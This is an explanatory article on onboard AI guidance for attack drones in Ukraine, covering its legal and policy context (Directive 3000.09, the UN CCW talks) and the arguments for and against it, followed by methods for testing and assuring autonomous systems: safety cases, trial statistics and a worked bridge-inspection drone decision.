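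Recognition is less reliable than tracking. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could find, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, whose German company makes recognition software, said the software identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. If that figure is a confidence score, it may not match how often the software is right.

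All these figures measure whether a drone found or hit something, but not how often it hit something it shouldn't have, which matters most to the legal dispute.

### What an onboard camera cannot establish

ZIR's software can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, but a vehicle's appearance may not show how it is being used. Both armies also use ordinary vans and pickups, so a drone that correctly identifies a minivan can't determine from that alone whether it is carrying ammunition or civilians.

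The law of war protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, which works because a pilot is watching. Recognition software that looks for infantry would need to detect raised hands, a dropped rifle or an injury. It would also have to tell a wounded man from one lying down to shoot, which even a pilot with good video can get wrong.

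Small details also become recognisable only when the drone is close to the target. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 30-degree view. At 1 kilometre, a 7-metre truck is 25 pixels long, but a 1-metre medical emblem on its side spans fewer than 4. If the software needs 20 pixels to recognise the emblem, it can't do so until the drone is 180 metres away, about 7 seconds before impact at 25 m/s. If a jammer reaches 300 metres, the pilot has already lost the video by then. The emblem should stop the attack, but only the drone's software could detect it at that point, and only if its designers had trained it to recognise the emblem and turn the drone away.

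CSIS says that AI software counters decoys and camouflage, but the same study lists inflatable tanks and fake artillery among the most pressing challenges. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb damaged bombers at Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse recognition software. Hitting a decoy mostly wastes a drone, but if developers respond to disguises by making the software accept looser matches, more civilian vehicles will match too, which is a greater danger.

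The scene can also change after the pilot marks a target. Someone walking covers about 17 metres in 12 seconds, enough to reach a parked vehicle from a nearby doorway. A drone flying alone at 25 m/s takes two minutes to cover 3 kilometres, and an ambulance could arrive in that time.

### When nobody can call off the attack

A pilot with a working link can turn the drone away if a child appears beside the target. Jamming prevents this because the pilot stops receiving video and the drone stops receiving commands. A commander who learns from another source that the target vehicle is friendly can't relay that to the drone either.

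Designers have to decide what the drone does when it loses the operator's signal. If it needs a continuous "proceed" signal, the enemy can make it abort by jamming the link. If it continues unless it receives "stop", jamming prevents the operator from calling off the attack. Terminal guidance exists to let the drone continue without a signal, so a claim that a human remains in control can be true only until the link is lost.

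Many accepted weapons also can't be recalled. An artillery shell may be in the air for half a minute, and a guided anti-tank missile may follow its target with no further input from the soldier who fired it. A drone that tracks one marked vehicle for 12 seconds is much like that missile. But if the drone searches for half an hour, its operator doesn't know at launch which object it will attack.

### Limits on target, area and time

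Operators can restrict the weapon before launch, but some restrictions depend on the equipment that jamming disables.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only certain types of target | Reliable recognition | None directly |
| Stay inside a set area | Accurate position | May fail if the drone relies on satellite navigation |
| Stop after a set time | A clock | None |
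| Abort when the lock is lost | Software that can detect a bad lock | None directly |
| Return to base | Position, battery and a safe way to land with explosives | May fail without satellite navigation |

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works best where appearance is a good guide to military use, as it is for tanks, artillery and attack drones more than for vans or people. A Shahed drone has nobody aboard, so the main risks in attacking one are hitting a friendly aircraft by mistake and dropping wreckage on people below. The limit still relies on the classifier, and where real targets are rare, most of the classifier's detections could be false.

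Limiting the search time gives the software fewer chances to make an error. Suppose a civilian truck enters the search area every 10 minutes on average, and the software mistakes 2% of them for military trucks. In a 10-minute search, the chance of attacking a civilian truck is about 2%. In two hours, if no real target appears first, it rises to about 21%. Halving the search area would also reduce the risk if it halved the number of trucks.

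An area limit also has to allow for navigation error. Suppose a drone without satellite signals drifts by 2% of the distance it has flown. After 20 kilometres it could be 400 metres from where it calculates it is, so its operators should keep the programmed boundary at least 400 metres inside the real one. After 200 kilometres the error could be 4 kilometres, enough to put the drone entirely outside a small search zone. An expert interviewed by UNN gave a 200-kilometre flight as an example of when a system error could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Drones that compare the ground with stored images can correct their drift unless fog or snow hides the landmarks.

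If the drone loses its lock, it should search only where the target could have gone. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s could be up to 30 metres from its last known position after 2 seconds. At a junction or in a column, another vehicle may be within that radius, so the drone should abort. It can then climb and try to return, fly to empty ground chosen before launch, or destroy itself. Self-destruction over a village could be worse than a crash with the fuse disarmed, so planners need to choose the response for each route. None of these responses helps if the software tracks the wrong object with high confidence, as the Lancet's may have done.

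The army also has to decide who may switch the function on. РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a Russian-language report on the Ukrainian trial, says the military will decide when to use autonomous guidance on particular missions. This lets a unit turn the guidance off near a town, but a higher command should limit the targets, area and time a unit may choose.

### Directive 3000.09

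A review before fielding can catch problems that a unit in a hurry will miss. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine, to examine whether using a new weapon would break international law. A software update that lets a drone search for targets, when it could previously only track them, should trigger a new review even though the drone looks the same. The Fourth Law's published plans, for example, go from guidance to automatic targeting on the same inexpensive hardware.

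Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main policy on such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under this policy, a drone that follows a vehicle its operator chose is "semi-autonomous", while one that searches a zone and picks a vehicle would be autonomous.

The version issued in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator, and when the link is jammed it can only stop. Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying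 to defeat it.

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons. Whether a weapon needs review therefore often depends on whether the operator really selected the target. The original 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that had lost communications from attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department can revise the directive without Congress, so anyone relying on it should check which version is in force.

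### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary law of war applies to them. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention, so a drone that only follows a marked vehicle may fall outside it. The draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" to keep the weapons it covered within the law, ThePrint reported in March. Some participants had already complained that earlier wording on predictability,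 traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

States also disagree about what "control" requires. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the word creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase. On that reading, a state could accept the text and still use a drone that finishes its attack without a link.

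The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no single state has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

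### The case for onboard guidance

Supporters compare a guided drone with the weapon an army would otherwise use. A jammed FPV drone may crash anywhere, and a unit that can't rely on drones may fire artillery instead. Suppose unguided drones hit 15% of the time and guided ones 75%. Destroying one target then takes an average of 6.7 unguided launches, 5.7 of which miss, or 1.3 guided launches, 0.3 of which miss. If one miss in 100 hurts a civilian, guidance prevents about 5 such injuries per 100 targets destroyed. It would reduce civilian harm overall if wrong locks caused fewer injuries than that.

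Guidance software also protects drone operators, whom Russian units hunt, by handling the final approach so that the operators can work from farther away. According to CSIS, new crews can learn to use it in as little as half an hour to a day, which matters to an outnumbered army. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a country fighting for its existence can't demand perfection, and that in many cases "20 percent is good enough".

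Human pilots also make mistakes, especially when tired or frightened, and Ukrainian decoys have routinely fooled Russian drone operators. On this view, critics are wrong to compare the software with an ideal pilot.

### The case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objects in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". An attacker must know enough to judge whether a target is military, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether to cancel if the facts change. The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest.

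A low average error rate wouldn't answer this objection. Whether harm is excessive depends on the target's military value as well as on who is nearby, and a camera can't detect military value. The commander can make that judgement before launch only if the target, area and time are narrow enough to predict what the drone will encounter. Two Ukrainian drone pilots expressed this concern to Kirichenko. One said a human should identify the threat first, and the other said algorithms shouldn't decide over human lives.

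Critics can also dispute the comparison with a jammed drone, because an army could instead choose not to attack or use a fibre-optic drone, which keeps its pilot. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* reports that new models engaged targets under jamming at ranges of up to 25 kilometres. If guidance makes strikes cheaper, an army may carry out many more of them, so total civilian harm could rise even if each strike became safer.

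The supporters are more persuasive than the critics about a drone that follows a marked tank for a few seconds, and about interceptors that attack uncrewed aircraft away from friendly ones. The critics' objections are stronger when drones search for people, or for ordinary vehicles where civilians are present, because nobody has shown that the software can make the judgements required, and no pilot could intervene.

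### Facts that would settle the practical dispute

Some critics would oppose a machine choosing to kill a person however accurate it was, and no measurement can resolve that. But armies could collect evidence on whether guidance reduces harm:

- **Hits per launch.** A unit could switch guidance on at random for half its drones, with the same crews, targets and jamming, and count every launch.
- **Wrong targets.** Reviewers who don't work for the maker would need to identify what each drone struck, including those that lost their link.
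- **Where misses land.** The supporters' calculation depends on how often a failed drone hurts someone, which nobody has published reliably.
- **The real alternative.** Commanders could record what they would have used without guidance: a fibre-optic drone, artillery or nothing.
- **Cancelled attacks.** Fibre-optic drones offer a way to measure what is lost when the link fails. If their pilots call off 1% of attacks in the last 12 seconds for legal or safety reasons, then 10,000 similar attacks without a link would include about 100 that a pilot would have stopped.

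## Testing the system and deciding whether to accept it

To find out how a system copes with weak sensing, testers have to weaken the sensing on purpose, because ordinary trials include too little fog, glare and dirt. They start from the assumption table and ask what could make the assumption in each row false.

### Injecting degradation

Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* lists lens flare and material stuck to the lens as particular problems for cameras. Radar suffers from speckle noise and from multipath reflections, echoes that arrive by more than one route. Testers can create some of these problems physically, by spraying a lens or pointing a lamp at it, and others by altering the data. Spraying the lens also tests the wiper, the heater and the degradation monitor. Altering a recording tests only the software that reads it, but testers can repeat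 the test exactly.

Testers should increase the severity of the degradation in small steps, because the runway monitors had more trouble with mild changes than with extreme ones. In some runs, the degradation should also build up slowly, as it does when fog thickens.

Five conditions, such as fog, rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and a weak data link, give 1,024 combinations if each has four levels. A well-chosen set of 16 covers every pairing of levels for any two conditions but leaves out most combinations of three, so experts have to add the ones they suspect will cause problems. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this for a road-sign detector by adding images that are hard for human drivers or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

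The edge of the design domain needs its own tests. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) asks developers to check what happens as a system approaches the edge from inside, crosses it, approaches from outside and re-enters. At each stage, the system may recognise the edge too early or too late, misidentify it, or keep its last answer for too long or too short a time. One example is a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow.

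### Scoring the whole system

Suppose a car makes 1,000 approaches to a stopped vehicle in fog. In 900 of them, it detects the vehicle and brakes in time. In the other 100, the monitor gives a timely alert 80 times, and the fallback prevents a crash in 72 of those 80. The remaining 28 approaches end in a crash, so the whole system fails 2.8% of the time.

Scoring the parts separately can hide a much worse result for the whole system. A monitor that responds correctly in 950 of the 1,000 approaches scores 95%, but all 50 of its misses could be among the 100 approaches where the detector also failed. With the same fallback, the car would then crash 55 times.

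Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, propose measuring how far a system strays from its ideal path when its parts are imperfect. A fault that matters little while a vehicle is moving steadily can matter a great deal during a critical manoeuvre. When sensing is weak, the ideal path has to be the one that a system with perfect sensing would take. If testers compare a robot only with its own plan, they will measure no deviation when it follows that plan into a person it failed to detect.

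A test also has to continue after the driver takes over, until the vehicle is stable. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady the steering, so a test that ended when the driver first touched the wheel would miss most of the recovery. Testers should also count needless alerts and stops, because otherwise a system that never moves would get a perfect score.

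### Simulation, test tracks and supervised trials

With simulation, testers can start before the full system exists and create scenes that would be rare or dangerous in reality, but they have to show that the simulation resembles the real world. On a test track the sensors and brakes are real, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that physical tests cover a limited range of scenarios for a limited time.

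Simulated weather often leaves something out. For example, software that greys a camera image to imitate fog doesn't reproduce droplets on the lens. Engineers also have to relate the simulation's settings to real conditions. Paterson and colleagues plot their sign detector's accuracy as they add fog to the images. The detector fails its requirement when the fog setting exceeds 0.5, and they would accept it if normal fog stays below that level. To check this, engineers first have to establish how many metres of visibility a setting of 0.5 represents.

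How well simulated fog predicts real performance depends on the sensor, the network and the weather model, so engineers have to measure it for their own system by testing the same scenes in real and simulated fog. Suppose a detector misses the target in 48 of 400 scenes in real fog, but in only 16 in simulated fog. The simulation then understates the miss rate threefold. Engineers also need to check whether the detector misses the same scenes in both. If it missed 48 in each but only 6 were the same, that would be about the overlap expected by chance, and the simulation would be useless for finding the dangerous scenes. The same checks apply to simulated rain and glare.

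Physical imitations also have limits. Artificial fog in a chamber affects the sensors as natural fog does, but the chamber may be too short to test detection at 100 metres.

Supervised trials on real streets show how often bad conditions occur and reveal some that nobody thought to simulate. But testers can't schedule fog, and a good supervisor intervenes before the system fails, so someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, as Waymo did by simulation. A sensible programme uses simulation to search for combinations of conditions that the system handles badly, then confirms them on a track with the real sensors and fallback before moving to the street.

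### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through them all without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the Patriot illustration, a commander needed a false alarm rate below 1 in 41,000. Demonstrating that would take about 123,000 trials without a false alarm.

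A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 195,000 trials. If engineers fix the fault, they can count the earlier clean trials only if they show that the fix wouldn't have changed those results.

The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A system that fails on average once in 41,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 123,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail less than about once in 1.2 million trials.

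All of this assumes independent trials. Suppose a robot makes its 123,000 crossings on 100 evenings, with 1,230 each evening. The crossings on any one evening share the same weather, streets and dirt on the lens. If those shared conditions completely determine whether the robot fails, the operator has only 100 trials, and up to 3% of evenings could be dangerous. For cases in between, a rough correction is

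effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of trials per evening and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with ρ at only 0.01, the 123,000 crossings are worth about 9,300, which supports a claim of about 1 in 3,100.

### Evidence that can replace some of the trials

Testers can greatly reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the conditions that cause trouble. Suppose fog affects 1% of crossings, and the operator will accept one fog-related failure in 41,000 crossings overall. The failure rate in fog has to be below 1 in 410, and showing this takes 1,230 fog trials without a failure. This approach relies on the 1% being right, and the fog trials don't test the system in clear weather. Paterson and colleagues similarly want test data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, from people who work independently of the developers. The failure rate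 on such data will be higher than in normal use, so testers have to adjust for how common each condition is.

Independent safeguards, such as two sensors, also reduce the number of trials needed, provided that somebody has tested their independence. Measuring margins helps too. Measurements showing that a robot stopped at least a metre short of the obstacle in every trial are better evidence than a list of passes, but they can't show how often the robot will fail to detect an obstacle and not brake at all.

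Mathematical proof can cover every state of a simple device such as a speed limiter, as long as the model matches the device. Proofs about neural networks are much narrower. Paterson and colleagues describe one that guarantees a network won't misclassify particular test images when the fog setting stays below a limit. They say such techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

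### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It links each tasking assumption to the evidence for it, so that a reviewer can see which claims have none. This is part of one for the delivery robot's road crossings:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot crosses only 20 mph roads | A comparison of its routes with the council's records | The council raises a limit |
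| Cars keep to the limit | A speed survey on those roads | Even 22 mph leaves no margin |
| The robot detects cars from 37 metres on a clear evening | Track tests with cars of different colours | The lens gets dirty |
| It registers when fog has shortened its range | Monitor tests in real fog | A new street has no familiar lamp posts |
| It then waits or turns back | Fallback tests in the same fog | Its map position is wrong |

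York's guidance provides templates for such arguments. Version 1.1, which Hawkins and colleagues issued in July 2026, mainly revises the part on verification. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Developers support it with separate arguments about operation inside the design domain and outside it. At key points they must also justify their confidence in the argument, for example by showing that their list of hazards is complete enough. For each test, they record beforehand the result they require, and they record why the test environment is realistic enough. They also keep a log of what they did, who did it and what went wrong.

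The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues covers only the work before deployment, and users must supply their own definition of "sufficiently safe". For the machine-learning parts, Paterson and colleagues describe a companion method that covers safety requirements, data, training, testing and installation. It includes a log of deployment assumptions, such as which camera the system will use and what scenes it will encounter. In their road-sign example, the images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that don't exist on British roads.

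UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision. The third edition came out in March 2023 and added examples for lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still listed it as the most recent edition in June 2026. A company that follows the standard writes a safety case covering prescribed topics, including foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors, and keeps it up to date throughout the product's life. Both the company and an independent assessor check it. UL says the standard extends to lightweight drones, and expects later standards to adapt it to particular products.

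UL 4600 sets no pass mark for detecting pedestrians. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard is not a test and quotes Phil Koopman: "We're not standardizing the product". The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so companies may combine it with others. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with ISO 5083 because it considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for automation at Levels 3 to 5.

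*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, handle uncertainty badly and depend on a good regulatory culture. The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Machine learning played no part in the accident. An independent review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An organisation can counter this by paying someone outside the project to find the weakest claim in the safety case, and by giving that person the test data as well as the finished argument.

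### Widening the deployment in stages

Few organisations can run 123,000 independent trials before launch, so the first months of use are partly a test. By the rule of three, a system that completes 600 trials without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 200, so another 2,000 trips could bring 10 failures. The operator should therefore arrange the first stage of use so that a failure does little harm, for example by keeping the robot at walking pace with someone beside it.

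The criteria for expanding the deployment should count trips separately for each condition, because three months of summer driving without incident don't show how the system performs in fog. The operator should also change one thing at a time. If a fleet moves to a new district and doubles its speed in the same week, and collisions increase, the operator won't know which change caused the increase.

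Operators have to write the stop conditions before the data arrive, because afterwards they can usually find a reason to excuse each incident. A serious injury should stop the fleet at once. For less serious events, operators can set the limit at a number that would be unlikely if the safety case were right. If the safety case allows one late alert in 1,000 trips, the chance of two or more in the first 300 is only about 4%, so two would be a good reason to stop and investigate. A named person who isn't responsible for revenue should have the authority to stop and restart the fleet.

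The system needs a new review when its task, location or software changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence is still valid after a material change, and Paterson and colleagues repeat their installation checks for every update to the model. The safety case shows which tests to repeat. A new camera affects every claim that relies on images, while a move from the pavement to the bike lane changes the distances at which the robot must detect things. To test a software update, engineers can run the same recorded scenes through the old and new versions. They should examine each scene the new version gets wrong, as well as the average performance.

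### Incidents with the wrong label

Stop conditions work only if the operator counts the right incidents, and any fleet could have labelling problems like Tesla's.

The worst case is when the label comes from the system under test. Suppose a fleet has 40 incidents in fog, and the degradation monitor detects the fog and alerts the driver in 30 of them. If engineers search the records for incidents that the monitor tagged as "fog", they will find those 30 and miss the 10 failures they wanted to count. The monitor will appear to work in every fog incident, although it worked in only 75% of them.

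Engineers should therefore take the weather from an outside source, such as a nearby weather station, and have people review a random sample of the remaining incidents. If 2,000 incidents are labeled "clear" and reviewers find fog in 6 of a random 200, about 60 of the 2,000 are probably foggy. If reviewers find none, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of about 30.

The record should list conditions separately from causes. A clerk who files a crash under "driver error" may be right about the driver, but the label omits that the car gave no warning in fog. Reviewers should be able to mark a condition as "unknown", since without that option they will often choose "clear".

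### A decision about an inspection drone

Suppose a company asks a bridge authority to let its 4-kilogram drone inspect a road bridge for cracks. The drone would fly at 3 m/s in daylight and at dusk, in dry weather or light rain, above a public footpath. One remote supervisor would watch four drones. These figures are invented.

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the drone needs 3.75 metres to stop. The company tested it on a full-size model of part of the bridge:

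| Tasking assumption | Test result | Safeguard offered |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects a 10 mm cable from 3.75 metres | 300 of 300 approaches in soft daylight, 158 of 200 facing a low sun | Fly at 1 m/s, which needs 0.75 metres, with a cage around the propellers |
| The monitor reports water on the lens before the drone hits anything | 91 of 100 tests | Return at the first sign of rain |
| The drone detects people on the path below | 180 of 200 tests by day, 110 of 200 at dusk | Close the path and post an attendant |
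| The software finds cracks longer than 20 mm | 380 of 400 on clean steel, 66 of 100 on rust-stained steel | An engineer reviews the images |

The cage and the closed path are strong safeguards because they work even when the drone's sensing fails. The company repeated its fallback tests with the cage fitted, spraying the lens without warning. The drone touched the steelwork in 4 of 60 tests but never fell. Returning at the first sign of rain is a weak safeguard because it relies on the monitor that missed the water in 9 of 100 tests. Reviewing the images is also weak because an engineer looking at the same image may also miss a crack that rust hides from the software.

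The company claims that the drone will fall less than once in 10,000 flights. In tests, it flew 300 times without a fall, at 1 m/s in dry daylight, on 30 different days. These results put the upper bound on the fall rate at 1 in 100 flights if the flights were independent, or about 1 in 10 if each day's conditions decided the outcome. Supporting the company's claim would take 30,000 flights without a fall, so the authority should ignore the claim and use the bound of 1 in 10.

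On an ordinary day, someone is under the drone 10% of the time, so with the path open it could fall on somebody as often as once in 100 flights, which is unacceptable. During the trials, people got past the barriers for 6 minutes in 100 hours, or 0.1% of the time, so the upper estimate with the path closed is once in 10,000 flights. This estimate assumes that falls and intrusions are unrelated, but a strong gust could knock over a barrier and bring down the drone together. The attendant should therefore order the drone to land whenever a barrier is down.

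The alternative is to send inspectors down on ropes, which injures a worker about once in 2,000 inspections. The restricted flights look safer even on the pessimistic estimate, but they move the risk from paid workers to people walking under a bridge. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who bear a risk often do not decide whether it is acceptable. The authority, which answers to the public, should therefore make this decision and publish its reasons.

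The verdict is to refuse the original request and accept a restricted version. The drone may fly at 1 m/s, with its cage on, in dry daylight, above a closed path. It may not point its camera near a low sun, and the operator can predict when this would happen from the time and the flight plan. One supervisor on site watches one drone directly, not through its camera. If the drone's safe limit is a 15 km/h wind with gusts of 20 km/h, it should stay on the ground when the wind exceeds 12 km/h, a margin that Hawkins and colleagues use in one of their examples.

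The drone is allowed to report cracks, but not to declare a joint sound if its failure could bring down part of the bridge. An inspector still examines those joints and all rust-stained steel by hand. This removes much of the saving the company promised, and the authority may decide that the remaining flights aren't worth the money.

The first stage is 100 flights at this bridge, on at least 20 different days. The stage ends at once if the drone falls or flies over a person. Two late alerts suspend it until someone outside the company has investigated. If the stage goes well, the drone may move to bridges of the same design with cables at least as thick. A new camera, new detection software or a request to share supervisors requires a new review.

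If the company improves the monitor, it can ask the authority to lift the ban on flying in rain. To show that the monitor misses water on the lens less than 1% of the time, the company would need about 300 tests without a miss. The tests should cover different drop sizes, light and wind, and each should continue until the drone has landed.
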